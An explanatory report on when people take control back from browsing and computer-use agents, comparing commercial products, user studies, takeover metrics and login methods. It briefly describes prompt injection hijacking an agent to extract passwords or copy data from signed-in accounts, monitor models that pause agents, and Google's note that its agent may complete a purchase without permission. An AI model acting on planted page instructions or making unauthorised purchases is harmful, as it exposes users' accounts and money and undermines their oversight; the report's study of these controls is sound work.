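# When people take control back from browsing and computer-use agents

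## What a takeover is and how control passes between person and agent

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating websites in a browser. Someone types a request, such as booking a hotel under a certain price, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls through the pages the person would otherwise have used. A computer-use agent does this with a whole desktop or phone, through its screen, mouse and keyboard, so a browsing agent is a narrower type of computer-use agent. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity, Meta and Manus all offer such agents to the public.

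Browsing and computer-use agents often need help partway through a task because a website asks for a password or card number or tests whether the visitor is human, or because the agent makes a mistake. In a takeover, the person performs some of the steps directly, in the agent's browser or desktop, while the task is still under way. The return of control to the agent afterwards is called the handback. Takeovers are one kind of intervention, which means anything a person does to change a running task, including pausing it, rejecting a step or sending a correction.

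### The agent's loop and four ways into it

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) announced a model that works from pictures of the screen and described the loop such an agent runs. The software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the material it can use to produce its next output. The model reasons in writing about what to do, based on the current screenshot and earlier screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types through a virtual mouse and keyboard. A new screenshot starts the next round, and the loop runs until the model decides that it has finished or needs something from the user. Each action is a step, and the full sequence of steps in a task, including the person's, is a trajectory.

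An agent built this way gets information about a page only from screenshots. If the software takes none while a person is using the mouse, the agent has to infer what happened from how the screen looks afterwards and anything the person tells it.

A person can take part in an agent's task in four ways. The least involved is answering a question the agent asks in the chat, such as which of two flights they prefer, so that it can continue. In a confirmation, the agent asks for a yes or no before performing a step, such as placing an order. In a takeover, the person performs the steps themselves. The person can also stop the task, leaving the remaining steps undone.

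Companies use "confirmation" and "takeover" loosely. Two OpenAI posts from the same day describe the same agent differently. One lists entering login details and responding to CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to try to tell people from automated software) as actions for which the model seeks "user confirmation". The other, *Introducing Operator* (2025), describes them as steps where the user takes over. Comparing products by who does the typing is more reliable than comparing them by label.

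It can also be unclear what a Stop button stops. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a Google help page for Chrome's browsing agent, describes what happens when Google's assistant Gemini Spark has started the browsing. Pressing Stop in the browser's side panel ends the browsing, but Gemini then tries to work out how to continue, possibly in a different browser on a remote computer. To cancel the task, the person has to press a separate Stop in Spark's text box.

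Takeovers also differ in who starts them. In an agent-requested takeover, the agent stops and asks the person to act. In a user-initiated takeover, the person steps in unasked, perhaps because the agent put the wrong item in the basket. Agent-requested takeovers depend on the agent recognising when to ask. Google says auto browse may mistakenly complete a purchase without permission, or ask the person to take over a step that Gemini can normally do. User-initiated takeovers depend on the person watching the task or returning to it in time.

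Sometimes a second piece of software interrupts the task. OpenAI gave Operator a "monitor model" that could pause the task if something on the screen looked suspicious. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026. A separate "Sentinel" agent has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the person for permission when needed. To the person, these interruptions look like any other request, although they don't come from the model doing the task.

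### One takeover, step by step

Operator, which OpenAI released to US Pro subscribers in January 2025, made the takeover widely known as a product feature. Anthropic had launched a similar agent, Claude's computer use, the previous autumn, and Google had launched Project Mariner in December, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* noted that both were still limited to small groups of users.

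Suppose a person asks Operator to restock their groceries on the delivery site Instacart. Operator opens the site in a browser on a remote computer, and the person can watch.

1. The agent reaches the sign-in page and pauses. OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs.
2. The person takes control of the remote browser and types the username and password into the site's own page.
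3. During this time, OpenAI says, Operator does not collect or screenshot what the person enters.
4. The person gives control back.
5. The loop restarts with a new screenshot, which now shows a signed-in account, and the agent goes on filling the basket.

OpenAI's assurance covers what the person types during the takeover, but not the pages that the login opens up. After the handback, the agent reads the account as it reads any other page, including saved addresses and past orders. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a later help page for Operator's successor, warns that signing the agent into a site can give it access to sensitive data and let it act on the person's behalf. The assurance is also OpenAI's description of its own system, and users have little choice but to take it on trust.

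According to the same help page, when the person hands back control, the agent tries to continue from where the work stood before the takeover, but it sometimes has to set up the run again or prompt the person a second time.

Operator also handed control back when it got stuck, and users could take over at any point without being asked. Getting stuck was common in early 2025. OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use, compared with 72.4% for people.

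Two further safeguards involved the user while leaving the agent in control. Operator was supposed to request confirmation before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email, so that the user could check the work first. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, it switched to "watch mode", in which the user had to supervise the agent as it worked. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that Operator's successor enforced this by pausing when the user became inactive. Watch mode requires the user's attention but not a decision, and it only helps if the user notices the agent's errors. Operator declined some tasks outright, such as banking transactions.

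OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The new product kept confirmations and watch mode, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users could interrupt, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has what the company calls a cloud browser.

The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a secure form that appears when the agent reaches a supported login page. The person's credentials go directly from the form to the remote browser, and the model does not see them. A routine login therefore no longer requires handing over the whole browser, and OpenAI keeps full takeover for cases where ChatGPT gets stuck or the person asks for it. Comparisons of these products can go out of date within months, since only four months earlier OpenAI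 did not allow sign-ins or payments in the cloud browser, and a task stopped if a site required either.

### Remote browsers and the person's own

Whether a person has to take over to log in depends largely on where the browser runs. A remote browser runs on the company's computers and starts without the person's logins. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its own cookies, the small files a website uses to remember a visitor, and does not use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the person's device. The first task on any site that requires an account therefore starts with a request to sign in. Later tasks don't need another login until the session expires or the user clears it. In *What is Cloud Browser?*, Manus advises people to log into the accounts they use most before they assign any work, so that the agent does not have to interrupt them.

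An agent that runs in a person's own browser can use that person's logins. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the company's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, clicks and types "using your existing logins". Google's auto browse can reach every site the person can. Microsoft says Copilot in its Edge browser is automatically signed in wherever the person already is.

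This avoids many interruptions but also removes a checkpoint. A remote agent sent to a person's bank for the first time has to stop at the login page, where the person can reconsider. A local agent may find the account already open. OpenAI seems to have designed the agent in its Atlas browser with this in mind. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that users can run the agent in a logged-out mode, without their existing cookies, and that it pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure they are watching.

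The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app runs on the person's own machine but keeps separate cookies and logins, so it too starts signed out. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends a Chrome extension for tasks that need an existing session. Manus warns that its cloud browser can set off extra bot checks because it connects from data-centre network addresses, and says that working in the person's own browser reduces them.

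Where the browser runs also affects whether anyone is there to respond. Google's assistant can use the local browser only while the device is awake and Chrome is running. A remote browser keeps working after the person closes their laptop, but if a site then demands a login, the task waits until someone returns to take over. That person controls the remote browser through a relayed picture of its screen. When MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* tested this in August 2026, the reviewer took over on an iPhone and got past a CAPTCHA after several attempts. On a Mac, the agent also asked for a takeover, but the screen had frozen or the login panel never appeared. This was one reviewer's test a day after release, so it is weak evidence of how often takeovers fail, but it shows that an agent can correctly ask for a takeover when the person has no working way to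 do it.

### What current products ask for

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of these controls. It documents 30 prominent agents, five of them browser agents, as of 31 December 2025. It grades autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and five offered a watch mode.

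Their sharpest contrast is between ChatGPT agent, which they place at L2 to L4, and Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, which they place at L4 to L5. ChatGPT agent required approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, while Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated", and users could not easily steer it until it had finished.

Perplexity's updates to Comet reduce that contrast. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reported in late 2025 that Comet now paused before logging into accounts or making purchases, and let users do the task themselves, allow the action once or allow it permanently. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* likewise reported that Comet would ask permission before sensitive actions. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, and the news reports relay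 the company's announcement, so none of these sources shows how consistently Comet stops. Still, Comet probably now asks users for permission at least some of the time.

A company's own accounts do not always agree with each other. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the things Claude may not do under any setting, while Anthropic's announcement of the new side panel says Claude asks before making one. If the guide is right, the person has to complete the purchase, which is effectively a takeover. Google's position seems to have shifted. At launch in January 2026, auto browse asked for confirmation before completing a purchase, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. Google's help page now lists finalising a financial transaction among the steps the person may have to take over.

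Manus asks users to take over mainly at verification steps, and Manus' *What can I do if I encounter browser access issues?* explains how to take over manually. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Users can see its browser, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported, and can type passwords into it without Muse seeing them.

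| Product | Where the browser runs | What triggers a request | Can the person take over at any time? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | Remote | New websites (by default), sign-ins, costly or hard-to-reverse actions, getting stuck | Yes, through a link that the person requests in the chat | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome | Person's own | Every action, or only those a safety check holds up, depending on the mode; in all modes, entering sensitive data and granting authorisations | The guide describes no takeover control | Anthropic, August 2026 |
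| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | Person's own; sometimes remote with Gemini Spark | Takeover: final payment, terms of service, new accounts. Confirmation: starting a task, messages, web forms, scheduling, sensitive sites | Yes, with a "Take over task" button | Google, 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Person's own | Logins and purchases | Not easily, according to the Index; users can choose to do the task themselves when Comet asks | Staufer and colleagues and The Hans India, late 2025 |
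| Manus | Remote by default; person's own through an extension | SMS codes, CAPTCHAs, multi-factor login | Yes | Manus; Manus, May 2026 |
| Meta's Muse | Remote | Emails, purchases and other sensitive actions | The announcement mentions only typing passwords into the browser | Meta, September 2026 |

The agents marked "yes" in the fourth column let people take over in quite different ways. In Chrome, the person presses a button on the tab where the agent is working. With the Manus extension, according to Manus, clicking into the agent's tab is enough to take over, and closing the tab stops the task at once. In ChatGPT Work, the person has to message the agent they want to interrupt and ask it for a link. That works for finishing a fiddly form but is a slow way to catch a mistake in progress, and OpenAI advises stopping the task when ChatGPT opens the wrong site.

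## How often people take over, at what point, and whether they hand control back

Counting takeovers requires a record of who performed each step. The companies that run commercial agents presumably have such records, but the most detailed published numbers come from two studies that used a Chrome extension Carnegie Mellon University researchers built to study shared control. Two other studies, one from Carnegie Mellon and one from Microsoft, observed people working with agents and reported what they did and said, but did not count takeovers.

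### The four studies

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an extension that lets a person and an agent share a task in the same browser. The agent shows its next step, highlights the button or text box involved and gives a reason. The person then has up to five seconds to object, and if they do nothing, the agent goes ahead. If they pause or reject the step, they can work on the page themselves for as long as they like, then press "resume" to hand control back. While they work, the extension logs their clicks and typing, and a language model turns the log into a list of steps. This list becomes part of the agent's history, so after the handback the agent has a record of what the person did and does not have to infer it from a screenshot.

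Three of the authors tested the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on test copies of websites. The tasks covered five sites for shopping, social media and technical work. The authors compared the agent alone, a person alone, and the two together, running the agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. This was closer to a demonstration than a user study, since the testers had helped design the controls.

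In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same extension, running GPT-4o, to 20 volunteers. Each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, and the resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 trajectories. The set tasks came from the Mind2Web benchmark and ran on live websites. They included finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000 and finding out how to request a police crash report in Virginia. Of the tasks people chose themselves, 58% were searches for information, and a few involved drafting a post, setting up a meeting or buying a sweater. The volunteers were 20 to 30 years old, and nearly all used AI tools several times a day. They were paid $10 for 60 to 90 minutes' work. They could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit.

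The agent in this extension could not ask for help, so every takeover in both studies came from a user who was watching.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studied two commercial products, Operator and Manus, in which either the user or the agent can start a takeover. The researchers recruited 31 people who had never used an agent, most of them frequent chatbot users, for one-hour sessions over Zoom. Each person spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks while thinking aloud. The tasks came from a set of three: planning a three-day holiday, making a slide deck, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple enough to finish. The interviewer generally did not answer questions about the interface, so people had to work out for themselves what the "Take Over" button did. The researchers analysed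 the sessions for recurring themes and report mostly descriptions and quotations.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft research prototype of the same name with 12 people for an hour each. Half of them had used a computer-use agent in the previous month. The prototype shows the person an editable plan before it starts, then works in a browser displayed beside the chat, and the person and the agent can interrupt each other. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting the tuna appetisers on a recipe site into a file, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. The researchers picked tasks that were likely to trigger the features that involve the user, so a count from these sessions would probably overstate how often people get involved in ordinary use.

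### How much of the work people do

These are the results for the 27 tasks in *CowPilot*. The last column gives the share of all tasks that succeeded with the agent taking the final step.

| Who did the tasks | Success | Agent steps per task | Human steps per task | Takeovers per task | Success with the agent finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
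| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Llama and a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5% |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – | – |

Help from a person roughly doubled GPT-4o's success rate, and the person performed only 1.14 of the 7.50 steps on average, or 15.2%. Person and agent together also beat a person working alone by six percentage points, but this is weak evidence. If all three authors did all 27 tasks, each arrangement had 81 runs, and the gap is only about five runs. The agent also judged whether its own work had succeeded, though the person using it could overrule that judgment.

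Takeovers lasted about 1.6 steps each and averaged 0.73 per task, so at least 27% of tasks had none. In the paper's illustrated example, the agent opens a list of forums, cannot find the one called "space" and gets stuck. The person opens the forum and presses resume, and the agent then finds the right post and its comments.

With the weaker model, Llama, the length of takeovers increased more than their number. People took over 1.15 times per task, compared with 0.73 with the stronger model, and each takeover lasted about 3.6 steps. They did nearly half the work and succeeded less often than people working without an agent. Someone who counted only takeovers would miss most of this difference.

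In CowCorpus, volunteers performed about the same share of steps as the researchers who tested their own tool in CowPilot. The volunteers averaged 1.6 of 8.7 steps (18%) on the set tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 (13%) on their own tasks, or about 16% across all 400 trajectories. So the 15.2% in CowPilot probably did not result from the researchers' familiarity with their tool. It may still be specific to the tool, because both studies used the same extension and model.

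People did less on the tasks they had chosen, which is a little surprising because they had their own preferences to protect. Huq and colleagues do not explain this, but the chosen tasks were shorter, and people may have picked tasks they expected the agent to handle.

The share of steps people perform is also a poor measure of their effort, because someone who performs 16% of the steps may be giving the task nearly all of their attention. On an average assigned task, the volunteers' own actions took 24 of the 117 seconds, but they could do little else in the other 93 because any step they failed to stop within five seconds went ahead. When asked whether the agent had made them faster, they gave an average answer of 4.05 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

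The studies of other agents offer only rough indications. The participant numbers that Mozannar and colleagues attach to their findings show that at least ten of the 12 people used the shared controls to deal with delays or apparent errors. But this "co-tasking" includes sending the agent a correction as well as working in its browser, so the figure covers interventions in general, not just takeovers. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants met at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. A takeover might have helped in these cases, but the figure does not count takeovers. Many of the 14 struggled to recover, and some did not realise that anything had gone wrong.

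How often agents ask for help is even harder to establish, and the only figures in these four studies come from a test without people. Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on 162 research questions with a second language model playing the user. The agent asked for help in 4.3% of tasks when the simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agent, and in 10% when the simulated user had extra information about the task. It could ask only for advice in text, because the simulated user could not operate the browser. The rate also depends on how developers word the agent's instructions. Magentic-UI was told to do its best with the other agents in its team before turning to the user. Mozannar and colleagues say they settled on this wording through informal use because developers have no guide to the right moment to interrupt. A rate reported by a vendor would therefore reflect a design choice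 as much as the agent's ability.

### Four ways to measure a takeover

An average number of human steps does not distinguish one long takeover from several short ones, or someone who fixes a filter and hands control back from someone who gives up on the agent and finishes alone. For CowCorpus, Huq and colleagues therefore calculated four measures for each participant. They call the events they count "interventions", but they define one as an unbroken run of steps by the person, so all of them are takeovers. The measures exclude cases where someone pauses the agent or rejects a step without then acting on the page.

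Suppose a person asks an agent to find running shoes under $100 and put a pair in the basket, and the task takes 12 steps. The agent performs the first four but chooses the wrong price filter. The person clears the filter and sets the right one (steps 5 and 6), then hands control back. The agent performs steps 7 to 11, and the person takes over again at step 12 to add their preferred pair to the basket.

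| Measure | How to calculate it | The shoe task |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Takeovers divided by all steps | 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17 |
| Intensity | Human steps divided by agent steps | 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33 |
| Position | For each human step, its number divided by the length of the task; then the average | (5/12 + 6/12 + 12/12) ÷ 3 = 0.64 |
| Handback rate | Takeovers followed by at least one agent step, divided by all takeovers | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

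The frequency and intensity figures for each real participant use sums over all 20 of their tasks, so long tasks count more than short ones.

Each measure has a quirk that matters to anyone using it on their own logs. Frequency depends on task length, so the same two takeovers in a 24-step task would score 0.08. Position is an average, so it can fall at a point where no takeover happened. The value of 0.64 corresponds to about step 8, when the agent was in control, because it averages a correction in the middle and a choice at the end. A person who stepped in at random moments would score slightly above one half (0.54 for a 12-step task), because the first step counts as 1/12, not 0, and the last counts as 1.

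The handback rate is the measure most likely to mislead. The shoe buyer's rate is 0.5 because they never handed control back after the takeover at step 12, but the task was over and the agent had nothing left to do. A low rate can come from people who have lost patience with the agent or from people who trust it but like to make the final click themselves. A builder could tell these apart by checking how many steps the person performed in the final takeover, or how far the agent had got before that takeover.

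### Late takeovers and control that stays with the person

The CowCorpus paper compares when different groups of users take over and whether they hand control back, but its text gives no average handback rate for all users. CowPilot's results allow a rough estimate. With GPT-4o, 95% of shared tasks succeeded, 52% with the agent taking the last step and 43% apparently with a person taking it. Since there were 0.73 takeovers per task, this suggests that people kept control after roughly six in ten takeovers, which puts the handback rate at about 0.4 at most. The estimate rests on averages and on three unusually expert users, so it is only good for an order of magnitude. Still, it suggests that people using this agent quite often stepped in near the end and finished the task rather than handing control back.

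For CowCorpus, Huq and colleagues looked for differences between people by running k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups, on the four measures. They asked for four groups and named them:

- Hands-off users rarely step in and leave the agent to complete most tasks.
- Collaborative users step in selectively and earlier than the others, and consistently hand control back.
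- Hands-on users step in often, perform many steps and alternate with the agent. Their takeovers tend to come relatively late, and they hand back some of the time.
- Users with the takeover style step in seldom and late, then tend to keep control and complete the task themselves.

The name "takeover" for the last group is confusing, because people in every group except perhaps the hands-off one take over. People in the takeover group differ in that they don't hand control back. The shoe buyer took over twice in one task and handed control back once, and would look most like a hands-on user if they behaved that way every time.

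There is little evidence that the four groups are distinct and stable, as the authors describe them. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and the authors do not report what happens with three or five. With twenty people, the groups average five members each. The averages imply about 25 human steps per person over the entire study, and far fewer for anyone who seldom stepped in, so a single task could change a person's handback rate substantially. The authors also describe members of the hands-off group as rarely intervening, but when they leave the group out of a later experiment, they say it contains no interventions. For a person who never takes over, position and handback rate are both zero divided by zero, so the clustering must have used some substitute value, which the authors do not report.

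The styles are probably best read as positions on two scales: how often people stepped in and how often they gave control back. These accounted for most of the structure when the researchers plotted the participants in two dimensions. A product can observe and adapt to both without deciding which type of person is using it. Whether people keep the same habits from one task to the next is less certain. The researchers say the patterns are consistent across tasks, but each participant used only one agent for little more than an hour, and someone who lets an agent look up baby names unsupervised may behave quite differently when it is filling in a visa application.

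### Figures that do not agree

The CowCorpus paper reports two sets of conflicting numbers, and one conflict is large enough to change its estimate of how often people take over.

The smaller inconsistency is that Huq and colleagues define intensity in two ways. Their formula divides human steps by agent steps, which gives 0.33 for the shoe task. The caption to their results describes it as the percentage of human actions across all trajectories, which would give 3 out of 12, or 0.25. They report an intensity of 21.63% for the set tasks and 16.06% for the chosen ones. Their average step counts give 22.5% and 14.8% under the formula, and 18.4% and 12.9% under the caption's definition. The formula comes closer to the published figures, but neither definition reproduces them. They may have averaged ratios calculated for each person or each task, which would produce slightly different results.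 The step averages are a better basis than the intensity column for comparing CowCorpus with CowPilot's 15.2%, which is a share of all steps.

The larger conflict is between the totals and the averages. The paper reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps in total. Multiplying the average steps per task by the 200 set tasks and 200 chosen tasks gives 2,640 agent steps, which is close, but only 500 human steps. People therefore performed 35% of the steps according to the totals, but 16% according to the averages.

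Discarded attempts do not seem to explain the difference, because they would have raised the agent's total as well. More plausibly, the larger number counts raw browser events. The extension records everything the person does on the page before condensing it into steps, so typing a single search could leave several events in the log. This is a guess, since the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

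Evidence elsewhere in the paper favours the averages. To train a model that predicts when people will step in, the authors prepared 1,498 steps from the three groups that did intervene, with roughly one intervention for every seven other steps, or around 200 interventions. If each is a separate takeover, 500 human steps would mean two or three steps per takeover, which is reasonable. With 1,476 human steps, each takeover would last about seven steps, almost the length of an average task. This assumes that the training data include nearly all of the takeovers, which the authors do not confirm.

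Recounting the raw trajectories would settle which figure is right. In February 2026, Huq and colleagues' project page linked to the paper, the trained models and the extension's code, but listed no download of the trajectories. Until someone does the recount, about one step in six is the better-supported figure, and one in three needs this caveat if reported as a finding.

### What these samples cannot show

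Little was at stake in these sessions. CowPilot's tasks ran on test copies of websites, where a wrong order has no real consequences. Most CowCorpus tasks ended in finding a piece of information. Shome and colleagues chose tasks that people would care about, such as a holiday, but asked for an itinerary, not a booking. These studies therefore contain few of the moments that commercial agents treat as the main reasons for a takeover, such as entering a card number or approving a legal agreement. With their own money involved, people might step in more often, or they might refuse to delegate the task, in which case no takeover would appear in the data.

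The participants were also paying attention, which ordinary users may not be. The five-second window in the CowPilot extension only works for someone looking at the screen. In the Magentic-UI study, five of the 12 participants said they would want to run tasks in the background, and one said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". People who aren't watching won't initiate a takeover, however badly the task is going. The rates in CowPilot and CowCorpus are therefore a rough upper limit on how often people catch errors in ordinary use, at least for agents of that quality.

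Volunteers chose which attempt to submit, which probably lowered the CowCorpus figures, since people would tend to send in the run that went smoothly. Their age and experience may also have affected the figures, though it is hard to say in which direction. Experienced users may spot errors sooner, but they may also write better requests and so have fewer errors to spot. Some novices in the study by Shome and colleagues did not understand what a takeover was for, and several wished for a pause or stop button while using products that already let them take control.

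The agents in these studies are also old. Both studies that counted takeovers used GPT-4o, which completed fewer than half of CowPilot's tasks on its own, and the other two date from the first generation of commercial browsing agents. Agents have improved a great deal since then. The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama suggests that people working with a better agent step in somewhat less often and for much less time. But a better model does not remove the need to sign in, and it may still fail a website's check that its visitor is human. Since 2025, corrections have probably become a smaller share of takeovers, and those required by a website or a company's rules have probably become a larger share. None of the four studies can confirm this, because the two that counted takeovers used an agent that could not ask the user to take over.

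Companies could fill most of these gaps from their own logs, and Perplexity has come closest. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), by researchers from the company and Harvard Business School, draws on hundreds of millions of anonymised records from Comet. The researchers call it the first large-scale field study of how people adopt and use general-purpose web agents. It covers who uses the agent, how intensively and for what, but its summary does not mention takeovers. No takeover count is known from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Manus or any other vendor either, although one may exist in a little-noticed document.

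Published counts are lacking, although researchers have suggested what to measure. Shome and colleagues recommend that evaluations report how often users have to pause, correct or redirect an agent, how long recovery from an error takes, how often the agent stalls without recognising it, and how clearly and safely it hands over sensitive steps. Privacy need not prevent such reporting. For example, OpenAI promised not to record what people typed into Operator during a takeover, but it could still have counted takeovers, because a count needs only when each one began and ended and who asked for it.

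## Logins and passwords

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they still can't work out a password they haven't been given. An agent in a new remote browser starts without the person's logins, and sessions in the person's own browser expire. Either way, the site asks for a password, which the person may not want to share. If they do share it, many sites also send a code to the person's phone, where the agent can't read it.

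### Four ways past a login page

Someone whose agent has reached a login page can let it in by any of these routes.

| How the agent gets in | What the person does | Does the model see the password? | If the person is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Types the password and any code into the site | No, if the company keeps the typing from the model | The task waits |
| Password manager | Approves the sign-in | No | The task waits, unless an earlier approval still counts |
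| Existing session | Nothing | No | The task continues until the session expires |
| Sharing the password | Gives it to the agent, for example in the chat | Yes | The task continues, unless the site wants a code |

A takeover works with the widest range of logins because the person can do whatever the site asks, such as reading a texted code or pressing a "Sign in with Google" button. The person also sees the login page and may notice if it looks wrong. But the login has to wait until they arrive. If the browser is remote, their password also passes through the company's computers, and companies differ in what they do with it. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect what people typed. According to Meta's statement in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, a password entered in Muse's browser goes into the same secure storage as any other credential, and the agent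 can sign in with it later, although the model never sees it. Someone who types a password into Muse's browser expecting to use it once may therefore have saved it for later tasks.

When an agent works in a browser session that is already signed in, the person isn't interrupted and doesn't have to share a password, but the agent can use every open account when the task may need only one. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, treats this as a serious exposure if an attacker hijacks the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. A hijacked agent could copy data out of any site where the person is signed in. Google responded by restricting each task to websites relevant to it. In the first version, Chrome tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type, and left a separate list of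 read-only sites for later.

Sharing the password takes the least setup and suits a task that runs overnight, but it is the hardest choice to undo because the person can withdraw access only by changing the password. The password enters the model's context, where a prompt injection might extract it, and it may stay in the chat history. It also gives access to the whole account for any later task.

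### How people read a request to sign in

In a study by Shome and colleagues, participants asked Operator for a presentation. Operator had no slide-making function of its own, so it went to Google Slides and repeatedly asked them to sign in using the "Take Over" button. One participant had assumed that the slides would be made inside Operator, and had expected to see an outline and some designs before any login.

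Some participants also took the "Take Over" button as a request to make the slides themselves. "You're throwing the job back at me," said one, who complained that Operator had not produced anything yet. That is a reasonable reading if you have just delegated a job. The label describes a change of control, but the agent only needed help with one small step and would then have carried on. Someone who misreads the request won't hand control back after signing in, because they think the rest of the work is now theirs.

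The timing made things worse. Logging in before assigning any work, as Manus advises, would have avoided the interruption. But the person who wanted to see an outline first preferred the opposite order, which has some merit because an early login requires users to trust the agent before it has shown that it can do anything useful. For slides, an agent could draft the text in the chat and ask for the Google account only when it needs somewhere to put the text.

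The participants' ratings are consistent with this, though they can't confirm it. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 69.8 for making slides, compared with 90.6 for Manus, which could build a deck itself. Operator scored higher than Manus for planning a holiday, 88.8 to 78.0. But presentation sites also frequently blocked Operator, perhaps because of their bot defences, so the sign-in requests can explain only part of the gap for slides. Each average comes from 10 to 13 people.

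Some participants objected to the login itself. "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information," one said. A takeover would have given Operator access to this person's signed-in Google account but not the password, which is still a good enough reason to hesitate. When runs stalled, some people tried switching to tools or ways of working that needed fewer logins.

People also disagree about how much sensitive information an agent should hold. In Mozannar and colleagues' Magentic-UI study, two of the 12 participants wanted the convenience of a system that knew their passwords, two wanted full control over sensitive information, and one was unsure and wanted a mix. The unsure participant was uneasy about giving the agent even a zip code, but assumed that most people would want it to fill in passwords, because the participant's own relatives kept forgetting theirs.

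Five people are too few to show how common either view is. They were also partly imagining the convenient option, since Magentic-UI runs its own browser and shares no cookies or credentials with the person's. The two camps probably disagree less than they seem to. An agent can sign in without knowing the password, so a password manager that asks the person first might satisfy most of the five.

### From typing to approving

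Products released in 2026 rely on this separation so that people don't have to take over to log in. In January, Google's *The new era of browsing* introduced auto browse, with the option of using Google Password Manager when a task requires a sign-in. In July, *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) announced that the password manager 1Password could do the same for Anthropic's Claude. The announcement, which promotes a product, describes the login page as a choice between giving the agent your password and stopping to do the task yourself. It leaves out the ordinary takeover, in which the person types the password and the agent then carries on.

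Suppose a small business owner asks Claude for a summary of the month's revenue from Stripe, a payments service. According to 1Password, the sign-in works like this:

1. Claude reaches the login page and asks 1Password for access, sometimes with a short reason. 1Password uses the request only to find matching logins. It displays the request as plain text, so that a hijacked agent can't imitate 1Password's own buttons.
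2. The 1Password app on the owner's Mac shows which login Claude wants. The owner approves it with a fingerprint, picks a different login or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page.
4. 1Password fills in the username, password and one-time code, provided that the page matches the website saved with that login. It submits the form and checks that the submission went through.
5. Claude starts reading the page again. If the submission failed, 1Password clears the form first.

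Claude receives the login's title, the username or email address, the saved website and whether the sign-in worked. Each approval covers one agent session and expires after at most nine hours. The user is prompted again in the next session.

The owner confirms the login with a fingerprint instead of taking over the agent's browser, so they can't forget to hand it back. They are also unlikely to mistake a fingerprint prompt for a request to make slides. They still have to be at their Mac, so a task that reaches the login page after they have gone to bed will wait, just as it would for a takeover.

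The owner also no longer inspects the login page. Captain (2026), in *Chrome's New AI Can Shop and Log In for You*, asked what would happen if Google's agent tried to log into a phishing site, a fake page that criminals build to collect passwords. Google answered that it checks whether sites are legitimate and that users must approve each sign-in. The approval is probably the weaker protection, since phishing works by convincing people that a page is genuine. 1Password requires the page to match the saved website, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

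Google and 1Password differ on how long approval should last. Parker described a confirmation before Chrome signs in through the password manager. Google now also keeps a list of sites where the person has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, which they can edit in the password manager's settings. Later sign-ins to those sites apparently require no typing or approval. Anthropic, by contrast, stresses that people approve credentials for each task, so Claude never has standing access to the vault.

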